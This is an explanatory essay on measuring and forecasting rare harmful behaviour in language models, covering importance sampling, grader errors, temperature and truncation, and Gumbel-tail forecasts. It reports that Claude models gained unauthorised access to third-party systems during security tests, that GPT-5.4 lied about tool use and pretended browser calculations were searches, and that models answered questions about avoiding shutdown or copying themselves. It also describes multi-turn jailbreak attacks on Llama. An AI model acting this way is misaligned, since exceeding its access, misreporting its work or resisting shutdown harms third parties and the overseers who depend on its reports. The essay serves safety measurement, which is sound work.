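Estimates that take less compute let Angell and colleagues test how much the wording of a request affects the probability of a harmful answer. They had another language model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewrites were ordinary paraphrases, not attempts to trick the target model, but many changed the probability by several orders of magnitude.

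One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The table compares the original wording with whichever of its 25 paraphrases had the highest estimate.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The highest of 25 estimates overstates the effect of a typical paraphrase. The values in the last column are easy to check because a few dozen plain draws would usually include a harmful answer. When the researchers drew directly from the paraphrases with the highest estimates, harmful answers did appear sooner. The first two values in the middle column are too small to check with 10,000 draws, so the size of the change is uncertain for Phi-4 and Llama. For Qwen, the original wording would produce about two harmful answers in 10,000 draws if the estimate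 is right, and the paraphrase still raised the probability about 2,000-fold.

A very small probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe when people ask for the same thing in their own words. Predicting the risk for untested requests also requires generalising from a sample of prompts to the whole population of prompts.

### Known probabilities down to one in a billion

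Yang and colleagues looked for events that were extremely rare but possible to check. In most of them, a chosen token, such as "Sorceress", appears within the first 10, 30 or 50 tokens of a continuation of "Once upon a time". They used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion.

Such an event is easy to measure because the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every step, including those it does not choose. For a target token v, each sampled text contributes

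P(v | prompt) + P(v | prompt, x₁) + P(v | prompt, x₁, x₂) + …

and the sum stops once v has appeared. The average of these sums over many texts is the probability that v appears at all. If v has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at each of 50 steps, every text contributes about 10⁻⁹, even though v itself never appears. The same texts also give an estimate for every other token. For the rarest tokens in the test, the standard error of the reference value was only about 1%.

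One method trains a copy of the model until the event becomes common, but penalises the copy for moving away from the original model's token probabilities. If the penalty is too weak, the copy produces the event in only a few easy ways and misses the others, and if it is too strong, the event stays rare. The method therefore adjusts the penalty during training, based on how uneven the sample weights have been so far.

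The methods were compared by how many draws each needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. By the rule of three, plain sampling needs about 3/p draws for an event of probability p. For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts from GPT-2, this was about 92 million draws, while the trained proposal model needed about 1,100. Including training, which took another 38,400 samples, the proposal model used about 950 times less computation than plain sampling. With 128 draws per estimate after training, 95% of the estimates for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 15 of the truth.

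The savings were smaller for Gemma-2 and for events that required three tokens. The table shows some of the three-token results for ten-token texts from GPT-2, with the same target of 95% within a factor of ten.

| Tokens required | Probability | Plain draws | Draws from the proposal model | Saving in computation, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in order | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017-fold |
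| "a", "the", "king", in order | 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11-fold |

For the most common event, importance sampling needed about 60 times as much compute as plain sampling because it required training a proposal model. The two methods needed equal compute at a probability of roughly 1 in 30,000. Allowing the tokens in any order made the event more common but harder to estimate, because the proposal model has to cover all six possible orders.

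A common error measure, the average of (estimate/truth − 1)², can hide estimates that are far too low. Such an estimate has a squared error of at most 1, while one that is 100 times too high has a squared error of 9,801. For one token with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, the estimates were the worst in the whole comparison, widely scattered and mostly too low, yet this measure showed the largest improvement over plain sampling for that token. Yang and colleagues therefore measured errors in factors of ten and treated an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

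### What the newest comparison can settle

Yang and colleagues also tested Dorman and colleagues' chain of edits. It was accurate for moderately rare tokens but recorded no events for tokens with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the chain's small steps, which make it hard to reach an isolated group of texts that has little in common with the current one. However, they gave the chain a computing budget only 38% larger than their own method's, whereas Dorman and colleagues generated about 8 million stories per score. A readability score also rises gradually, so it gives a chain more guidance than a token that is either present or absent. The test is therefore good evidence that the chain is inefficient for this kind of event, but it does not establish how accurate the original readability estimates were.

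Yang and colleagues criticise Angell and colleagues' method without having run it. They point out that the method needs examples of the event to choose a proposal model, and that examples of a very rare event are hard to find. Angell and colleagues can take these examples from altered models, which give harmful answers more often, so the objection is strongest when none of the altered models produces the event. Yang and colleagues also note that the smallest nonzero reference probability in Angell and colleagues' work was 10⁻⁴.

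By contrast, Yang and colleagues checked their own estimates for probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹ for single tokens and about 10⁻⁶ for combinations of three. They could do this because the model's token probabilities already give a way to measure such events with less computation, so importance sampling is not needed for them in practice. Whether an answer is harmful depends on the whole text, so no similar formula is available, and plain sampling would take far too many draws. Comparing estimates from two different proposal models takes less computation and can reveal a way of producing harmful answers that one of them missed, but not one that both missed.

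## What does a measured tail probability depend on?

A tail probability, even if measured exactly, applies only to the model, prompt distribution, decoding settings and grader used in the test. Changing any of these can change the probability by orders of magnitude. Calculating the risk of a whole deployment from the probabilities for single answers also requires an assumption about how the answers depend on each other.

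### Prompts made from random numbers

RARETRAP, Eshra and colleagues' method for finding runaway answers, draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution. It converts them into 40 points in the embedding space of a "surrogate" model, where every token in that model's vocabulary has a position. The token nearest to each point goes into the prompt. The 40 tokens need not form a sentence, but anyone can reproduce the distribution of prompts exactly.

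They measured how often a prompt led to an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, and how often to almost pure repetition. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts led to the outcome being measured, they reported that share. Otherwise they used splitting on prompts instead of outputs. The table gives the chance of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens for eight open-weight models, with two choices of surrogate.

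| Model | Surrogate is the model itself | Surrogate is Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Changing the surrogate lowered Nemotron's figure 59-fold and raised Mistral's almost fivefold, so no single factor converts one column into the other. The effect also depends on which behaviour is measured. For Qwen3.8-27B, one of two newer models in the study, switching from one small surrogate to another raised the chance of a very long answer from 7.2% to 8.6% but cut the chance of extreme repetition from 5.0% to 0.09%.

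The measured tail probability also depends on how random numbers are mapped to tokens. In a smaller test on Nemotron with the surrogate unchanged, at least half of the prompts produced answers that reached the length limit under RARETRAP's mapping. Under a simpler mapping that ignores how the embeddings are spread out, 95% of the answers were shorter than about 850 tokens.

With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort did so on about one in 3,000. In nearly all the GPT-5.4 cases, hidden reasoning used up the allowance, so the user would have seen no text. A safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude, so Claude's rate reflects both the model and the filter. If the one-in-3,000 figure counts blocked prompts as short answers, the rate among unblocked prompts was closer to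 one in 800.

Eshra and colleagues checked their estimates for four configurations against plain sampling and found good agreement. They claim accuracy only within the range these checks cover. They offer the figures for comparing models, not as deployment rates, and each comparison holds only for the prompt distribution used. Qwen3.8-27B was 55 times as likely as Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to give a very long answer under one surrogate prompt distribution, but 13 times as likely under the other.

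### Failures that cluster in a few inputs

Ordinary prompts can also concentrate risk. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three fairly small models on nine school mathematics problems with changeable names and numbers. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%. They generated about 100,000 versions of each problem and took a majority vote over several answers to each version.

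A single value often appeared in most of a model's failures on a problem. The fraction of blue balls was 2/7 in 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's failures on the juggling problem. The number 35 appeared in 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures on a second problem, where the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. The number of cups of water was 1 in 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures on a third problem, because the model kept converting cups to teaspoons when it should not have.

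Suppose that a value such as two sevenths appears in one version out of 20 and causes 82% of the failures. A test set that leaves it out gives about a fifth of the overall failure rate. For a user whose work always involves it, the rate is about 16 times the overall rate. Kim and colleagues give every version equal weight, which makes the rate well defined, but nobody knows how often the value comes up in real use.

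On one of the problems, the three models failed on 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061% of versions. An ordinary benchmark would be too small to detect these differences. When a model had no failures in a million evaluations, Kim and colleagues report an upper limit of 0.00053% on its failure rate, which is low enough for 99.999% reliability. However, the evaluations reused a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per version, so this limit does not account for errors too rare to have appeared in the pool.

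### How many of the users are attackers?

For harmful requests, the rate depends heavily on how many people are trying to cause harm. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, make this share an explicit parameter, η. They had one model attack Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over up to 20 turns per request, and counted a jailbreak when a safety model, Llama Guard, put the probability that the response was unsafe above 0.8. Their formula for a whole population of users is

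P(jailbreak) ≈ η × P(jailbreak | attacker)

The attacks succeeded on roughly 5% to 25% of turns. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the overall rate is between one in 20,000 and one in 4,000 per turn. If one user in 100,000 is an attacker, the rate is a hundred times lower, even though the model is the same.

The formula leaves out ordinary users because it assumes they contribute almost nothing. If η is 0.001 and 10% of attacks succeed, attackers produce one jailbreak per 10,000 turns. Ordinary users would produce as many if one in 10,000 of their turns went wrong, and a lower rate would be enough if η were smaller. Wang, Dong and colleagues describe the formula as a rescaling, not a model of how users behave. Their splitting method came within 2.6% of reference rates that were uncertain by about 28%, but this agreement provides no information about the value of η for any real service.

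Developers can test a new model on recorded conversations instead of guessing what users will send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Their predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 1.75 on average with recent ChatGPT conversations, and by 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. When they kept the model and test environment fixed but replaced conversations from the GPT-5.2 period with ones from the GPT-5.4 period, the rate in each category changed by at most about 2.5-fold. Switching between two samples of real conversations thus affects the measured rate far less than switching between two sets of random tokens. But these behaviours were common enough to count directly, and a very rare one may depend on a few unusual prompts that either sample could miss.

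### Temperature and truncation

A measured tail probability also depends on the decoding settings. At temperature T, the software raises each token probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the likelier tokens.

Take a step with only two possible tokens, where the odds of the rare one are 1 to 10,000 at temperature 1.

| Setting | Odds of the rare token |
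|---|---|
| Temperature 1.2 | 1 to about 2,200 |
| Temperature 1 | 1 to 10,000 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 1 to about 518,000 |
| Temperature 0.6 | 1 to about 4.6 million |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.95 | zero |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 makes the rare token about 52 times rarer. An answer that needs two such tokens becomes about 2,700 times rarer. A test at temperature 0.7 can therefore miss behaviour that appears regularly at temperature 1.

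Lowering the temperature can also make a bad answer more likely. If the token that leads to a bad answer is the most likely one, with probability 0.6 against 0.4, a temperature of 0.7 raises its probability to 0.64, and greedy decoding always selects it. Eshra and colleagues used greedy decoding for the open-weight models, so the rates they measured may not hold when the same models sample at random.

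Temperature alone never makes a token impossible. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that the long tail of unlikely tokens typically holds a few percent of the probability at each step. At 3% per step, 95% of 100-token answers would contain at least one token from that tail. Most software therefore also truncates the distribution by removing unlikely tokens before it samples. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines the common rules:

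- Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability passes a threshold p.
- Min-p keeps tokens that are at least a set fraction as likely as the likeliest one.
- Epsilon sampling keeps tokens above a fixed probability.

In the two-token example, the common token alone reaches a top-p threshold of 0.95, so the rare one has a probability of exactly zero. Top-k with k = 2 would keep it. Top-p may also keep the rare token at another step, where the probability is spread over more tokens, so truncation can rule out some token sequences that lead to a behaviour while leaving others possible. The zero holds only under that sampling setting, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can turn truncation off.

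### When false alarms outnumber the real cases

A measured tail probability also depends on the grader, the person or program that decides which outputs count. Suppose that one output in 100,000 is harmful, and that a grader flags 90% of harmful outputs (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). In a million outputs, it flags 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Less than 1% of its flags are correct, and the flagged rate is about 100 times the true rate.

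The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, subtracts the expected false positives and then allows for the missed cases:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.00100899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.00001, the true rate. But the calculation subtracts two almost equal numbers, so it is sensitive to sampling error. In a million outputs, the number of false positives typically varies by about 32 from sample to sample, while the grader correctly flags only about 9 real cases. Measuring the true rate to within 10% would take about 1.2 billion outputs, compared with 10 million for a perfect grader.

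That assumes we know the false-positive rate exactly. In practice, people label a calibration set, and the grader's errors on it provide an estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. With true rate θ, flagged rate r among n outputs, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, it is approximately

[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² · s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

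where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs in the calibration set. When θ is tiny, the last term almost vanishes and the middle one dominates unless m₀ is enormous. With 10,000 labelled harmless outputs, the standard error from that term alone is about 0.00035, which is 35 times the rate we want to measure. Reducing it to a tenth of the true rate would take over a billion labels. If the calibration set happened to give a false-positive rate of 0.11% instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate would be negative.

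The same uncertainty makes it almost impossible to certify a model as safe. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that approves a model only if its flagged rate is low enough to rule out a true failure rate above a chosen limit, after allowing for errors in calibration. With the grader above, 10,000 labelled harmless outputs and a limit of one in 100,000, the flagged rate would typically have to be below about 0.05%. False positives alone produce a flagged rate of 0.1%, so even a model that never gave a harmful answer would almost always fail the test.

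Importance sampling does not solve the problem of false positives. Harmful outputs from the proposal model usually have tiny weights, but a harmless one can have a weight close to 1. In the earlier example of an event with probability 10⁻⁶, wrongly flagging one such harmless output among 1,000 draws would add about 0.001 to the estimate, which is a thousand times the true value.

Having people review everything the grader flags helps, but only if they very rarely make mistakes. In a million outputs, they would read about 1,009, find the 9 real cases and divide by the grader's sensitivity to get 10. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the 1,000 false alarms, they would add about 10 cases, roughly doubling the result.

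### Errors that graders actually make

Measured false-positive rates are mostly well above 0.1%. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested graders on answers containing deliberate manipulation, such as hidden advertising or false claims of expertise. The researchers had prompted models to produce the manipulation, so they knew which answers contained it. In the harder version of the test, the graders were not told what kind of manipulation to look for.

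*SITO* (2026) tested a commercial service that screens text for fraud, bullying and other harms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 for a more neutral task, deciding whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point.

| Grader | Source | Harmless or negative cases flagged | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Srivastav and colleagues | 66% | 2% |
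| GPT-4.1 | Srivastav and colleagues | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | Srivastav and colleagues | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | Srivastav and colleagues | 3% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | 3.2% | 12.9% |
| Commercial service, English text | *SITO* | 1.3% | 11.4% |

Some of the flags counted as false positives in the manipulation test may have been correct, because an answer could contain a second kind of manipulation that the label did not cover. The test was otherwise easy, because the manipulation was obvious and occurred within single answers. Half of the answers were manipulative, and at that share 88% of GPT-5.4's flags would be correct. If one answer in 1,000 were manipulative, only 0.7% of its flags would be correct.

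Most calibration sets are too small to establish a low false-positive rate, even when the grader produces no false positives on them. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports 3 false positives in 200 cases for one grader and 1 in 200 for another. The second count is consistent with any rate from about 0.01% to 2.8%. That is precise enough for the behaviour the paper studies, which appears in about 11% of answers, but useless for a behaviour found in one answer out of 100,000.

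Missed cases cause the opposite error, making the measured probability too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automatic judge in a working system of AI agents that handle transactions, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. On one set of conversations it flagged nothing. As the paper points out, a flagged rate near zero from such a judge is almost no evidence of the true rate.

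The correction formula also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in the calibration set as in the test. Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid for a different mix of outputs as long as those error rates depend only on whether an output is truly good or bad. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a clear violation of this condition. When Gemma 4 31B graded answers to biology questions, its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate was 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same calibration for both models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. *SCARCE* had a similar problem with a different type of jailbreak, where its estimates were off by about 42% with the old calibration and by 2.9% with a new one.

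When the behaviour is rare, much smaller shifts are enough to distort the estimate. If a new set of prompts raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.11% and nobody recalibrates, the corrected rate in the earlier example rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 8,000.

### Attempts that depend on each other

If a system fails once in 1,000 attempts, it is tempting to conclude that three attempts in a row will all fail only once in a billion. The correct formula is

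P(all three fail) = P(1st fails) × P(2nd fails | 1st failed) × P(3rd fails | first two failed)

and the later factors equal the first only if earlier failures carry no information. They usually do carry some, as the slow decline of unsolved problems under pass@k shows.

How much majority voting reduces a model's failure rate depends on whether its errors are concentrated in particular inputs. Suppose a model gets one question in 1,000 wrong every time and all the others right. A majority vote over 16 answers still fails on one question in 1,000. If every attempt at every question instead had an independent one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the vote would fail at most about once in 10²⁰ questions. Kim and colleagues found that larger votes removed the scattered errors and left the systematic ones, so the remaining failures were more concentrated in particular inputs.

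Retries add another kind of dependence when each one uses the results of the last. An AI agent that reads an error message before trying again is answering a new prompt, with a new probability of success. The message may help the agent correct its mistake, or its earlier reasoning may lead it to repeat it. Pass@k assumes independent attempts, so it covers neither case.

Long conversations work in the same way, because every turn becomes part of the next prompt. If an attacker succeeds on 10% of turns and the turns are independent, 88% of 20-turn conversations contain a success. If instead 10% of requests succeed on every turn and the rest never do, only 10% of conversations contain one. The per-turn rate is the same in both cases, so we can't calculate how many conversations go wrong from that rate alone. Williams and colleagues regenerated only the next response in each recorded conversation.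 In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their predictions, but they were predicting the rate of misbehaviour in single responses.

Copies of one model can also fail together. If a model always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the others, the chance of failure across 1,000 copies depends on whether they share a prompt. When each copy receives a different random prompt, there is a 0.1% chance that at least one fails and almost no chance that they all do. When they all receive the same random prompt, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all 1,000 fail, and otherwise none do. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. Treating copies that share a prompt as independent therefore overstates the chance that any fail and greatly understates the chance that they all fail at once. The second error matters most when one copy checks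 another's work, since a prompt that misleads the first is likely to mislead the second.

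## Can rare dangerous behaviour be forecast before deployment?

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know whether a dangerous answer is likely to appear anywhere among the millions or billions that the model will write. That chance, of at least one occurrence across all queries in a deployment, is the aggregate risk. If every query has the same probability p of producing the behaviour, and the answers are independent, the aggregate risk after n queries is

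1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million, this comes to 9.5% for 100,000 queries, 63% for a million and 99.995% for ten million.

Real queries carry different risks, so each needs its own probability:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n) ≈ 1 − e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_n))

The approximation is close when all the probabilities are small. The risk then depends only on their sum, which is the expected number of occurrences.

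Suppose a deployment receives a million queries, and nearly all of them have a one in ten million chance of producing a dangerous output. Together these add 0.1 to the expected number of dangerous outputs. If the other hundred queries each have a 1% chance, they add 1, and blocking them would cut the risk of at least one dangerous output from 67% to 9.5%. If those hundred each had only a 0.01% chance, blocking them would cut the risk only from 10.4% to 9.5%.

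The highest per-prompt probability of dangerous behaviour grows with the number of prompts. If ten times as many prompts typically raise it more than tenfold, the rarest, worst prompts contribute most to the sum of the per-prompt probabilities. If they raise it less, the less extreme prompts contribute more because there are so many of them. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the growth must eventually slow.

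### Low rates and large losses

Every occurrence counts equally towards aggregate risk, however much damage it does. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an error that costs $1, and one in 100 million causes a failure that costs $50 million. In a billion answers, the errors cost about $1 million and the ten or so failures cost about $500 million. The cost of a single failure may also have a heavy tail. If it follows a power law with a tail exponent of 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite even if we know exactly how often failures occur.

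Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four rare and severe events in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

The estimated rate of such incidents depends on which transcripts we count. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe as these four, which gives about one incident in 120 million. But three of the four came from about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. These rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, which is too much to explain by chance, even with so few incidents. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner,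 so they are not independent, and the number of misconfigured test environments probably matters more than the number of transcripts.

The count could also be too low. An automatic filter first searched for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the filter selected. Any incident that either stage missed is absent from both rates.

### A line through the worst prompts

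The Gumbel-tail method forecasts the highest per-prompt probability in a large deployment from a much smaller test. Jones, Tong and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. It has six steps:

1. Draw m prompts from the prompt distribution and estimate the per-prompt probability p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
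3. Take the ten highest scores. The share of prompts that score at least as high as the kth of these is about k/m.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten points, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score that one prompt in n exceeds, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Convert it back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line means that the scores have an exponential tail, so their maxima follow a Gumbel distribution. It also means that −ln p for the worst prompt falls as a fixed power of n.

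Suppose the highest per-prompt probability, p, is typically 0.0001 among 100 prompts and 0.001 among 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 0.75 times its earlier value, and the method applies the same factor for every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Score ψ | Highest per-prompt probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
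| 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.64 | about 0.006 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 | about 0.02 |

If the probability itself were extrapolated, rising tenfold with each tenfold increase in prompts, it would reach 0.01 at ten thousand prompts, 0.1 at a hundred thousand, 1 at a million and an impossible 10 at ten million. Extrapolating its double logarithm instead keeps the forecast below 1.

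In this example, the worst prompt contributes little to the aggregate risk. If the fitted line holds for the riskiest 1% of prompts, the 1,000 such prompts in a deployment of 100,000 would produce about 0.5 occurrences on average. This gives an aggregate risk of about 40%, although the worst prompt has only a 2% chance of producing the behaviour. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single prompt was very dangerous.

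Jones and colleagues offer an intuition for why the scores should have an exponential tail, based on an analogy with training. A model's loss falls roughly as a power of the compute used to train it. Trying more prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so the worst prompt's −ln p might fall in the same way. Extreme value theory supports the assumption only partly, because normally distributed scores also have Gumbel-shaped maxima, but their tail curves downward on the graph where the method draws a straight line. In the example, a normal curve through the same two points would give 0.004 and 0.012 instead of 0.006 and 0.02, so the choice of shape changes the results by less than a factor of two at this distance.

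### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing. The prompts were designed to draw out harmful information, and the researchers removed any that already contained the key word of the answer. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the behaviour of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

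The baseline assumed that −ln p has a log-normal distribution, which is the same as fitting a normal curve to all the scores.

| Forecast of the worst prompt | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| The same error as a factor | about 50 | about 240 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. Across all forecasts, the average error was a factor of 50, so the other 28% must typically have missed by a factor of more than a thousand. Many of those misses may have little practical importance, since the probabilities were often tiny and the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

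Larger tests made the forecasts more accurate. With 1,000 prompts, the typical error was a factor of 16 to 29, depending on the size of the deployment. With 100 prompts, it was a factor of 22 to 179.

The gap between the methods was wider when they forecast the share of prompts that would exceed a high probability, such as 0.5, that almost no prompt had reached in the test. The Gumbel-tail method was typically off by a factor of 6 or 7, and the log-normal baseline by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. The worked example suggests that the normal shape only partly explains the baseline's larger error. The baseline's fit also uses all the scores, most of which lie far from the tail, while the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest.

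In a safety test, overestimating risk is usually better than underestimating it. The Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate, and its overestimates tended to grow the further it extrapolated. This bias is reassuring when deciding whether to release a model, but less useful when comparing two models with test sets of different sizes.

### What the forecast takes for granted

Jones and colleagues' method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same population, and so do Angell and colleagues' forecasts for unseen prompts. The assumption held in Jones and colleagues' experiments because they drew both sets from a single pool. Real attackers, however, change their prompts when the first ones fail, and even the innocent paraphrases that Angell and colleagues tried could raise the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

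Most of the experiments also used the probability of one exact harmful sentence as a proxy for harm. This is easy to compute from the model's token probabilities, but it understates the true risk because the model could express the same information in many other ways. Another proxy was the probability of a key word once the model had begun the sentence, which matters only if an attacker can write the start of the answer.

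In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. This measure is closer to real harm, although a warning or a refusal can also contain the key word. The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by 0.17 on average, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether its probability would pass 0.5.

The method also works only if the test already includes prompts from the relevant tail. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a separate group, such as an unusual language or file format, with a 50% chance of a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 prompts would contain no such prompt 90% of the time. The ten highest scores would then come from ordinary prompts, and a forecast like the one in the table would put the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 prompts at 0.006. We cannot learn from the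 experiments how common such groups are in real traffic. The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries, far fewer than a service that answers billions a day.

Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a task such as sales or medical advice. They then had it answer multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error in forecasting the worst system prompt was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. Where no system prompt in the test set had passed 0.5, the errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18. The attack described below gives reason to doubt that multiple-choice answers predict what a model does in a long task.

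### Rehearsing a release with old conversations

Williams and colleagues reduced the mismatch between test prompts and real ones by having the new model write the next answer in recorded ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5 then graded the answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from encouraging extremism to lying about tool use. After release, they graded real traffic with the same instructions and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

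The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Across three releases and 20 behaviours, the correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some behaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that each behaviour would be as common as in its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

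Williams and colleagues had also preregistered a harder test, predicting that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than assuming no change. The simulation failed this test because, although it did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The researchers had improved their procedure in the meantime, so they froze the final forecasts only after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the outcomes.

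Some of the results, in cases per 100,000 answers, show why the score was mixed.

| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Outcome for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was most useful when a behaviour's rate changed. For eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, its forecast was more accurate than assuming no change. Across all three releases, it predicted the direction of changes that large 84% of the time.

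The largest error was for calculator hacking, which occurred 21 times as often as forecast. In this behaviour, the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software environments. The largest errors remained when they ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on its own users' conversations.

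The same grader produced the numbers for both forecast and outcome, so we cannot find its mistakes by checking whether the two agree. For extremism, the rate of all flags was 4.6 in 100,000, so the false-positive rate can hardly have been much higher. But we do not know how many of those flags were correct or how many real cases the grader missed.

### What a million conversations leave out

The researchers also searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed beforehand, and found none. They calculated that they could rule out any new kind with a rate above 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average. They required ten cases for a discovery, allowed for up to ten new kinds, and assumed that their search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. This limit is almost seven times as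 high as the 3/n bound for a single behaviour with a perfect grader.

In a service that gives a billion answers a day, a behaviour just below the threshold would appear more than 28,000 times daily. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would miss it 90% of the time. They suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting for the oversampling, as importance sampling does, but they did not test this.

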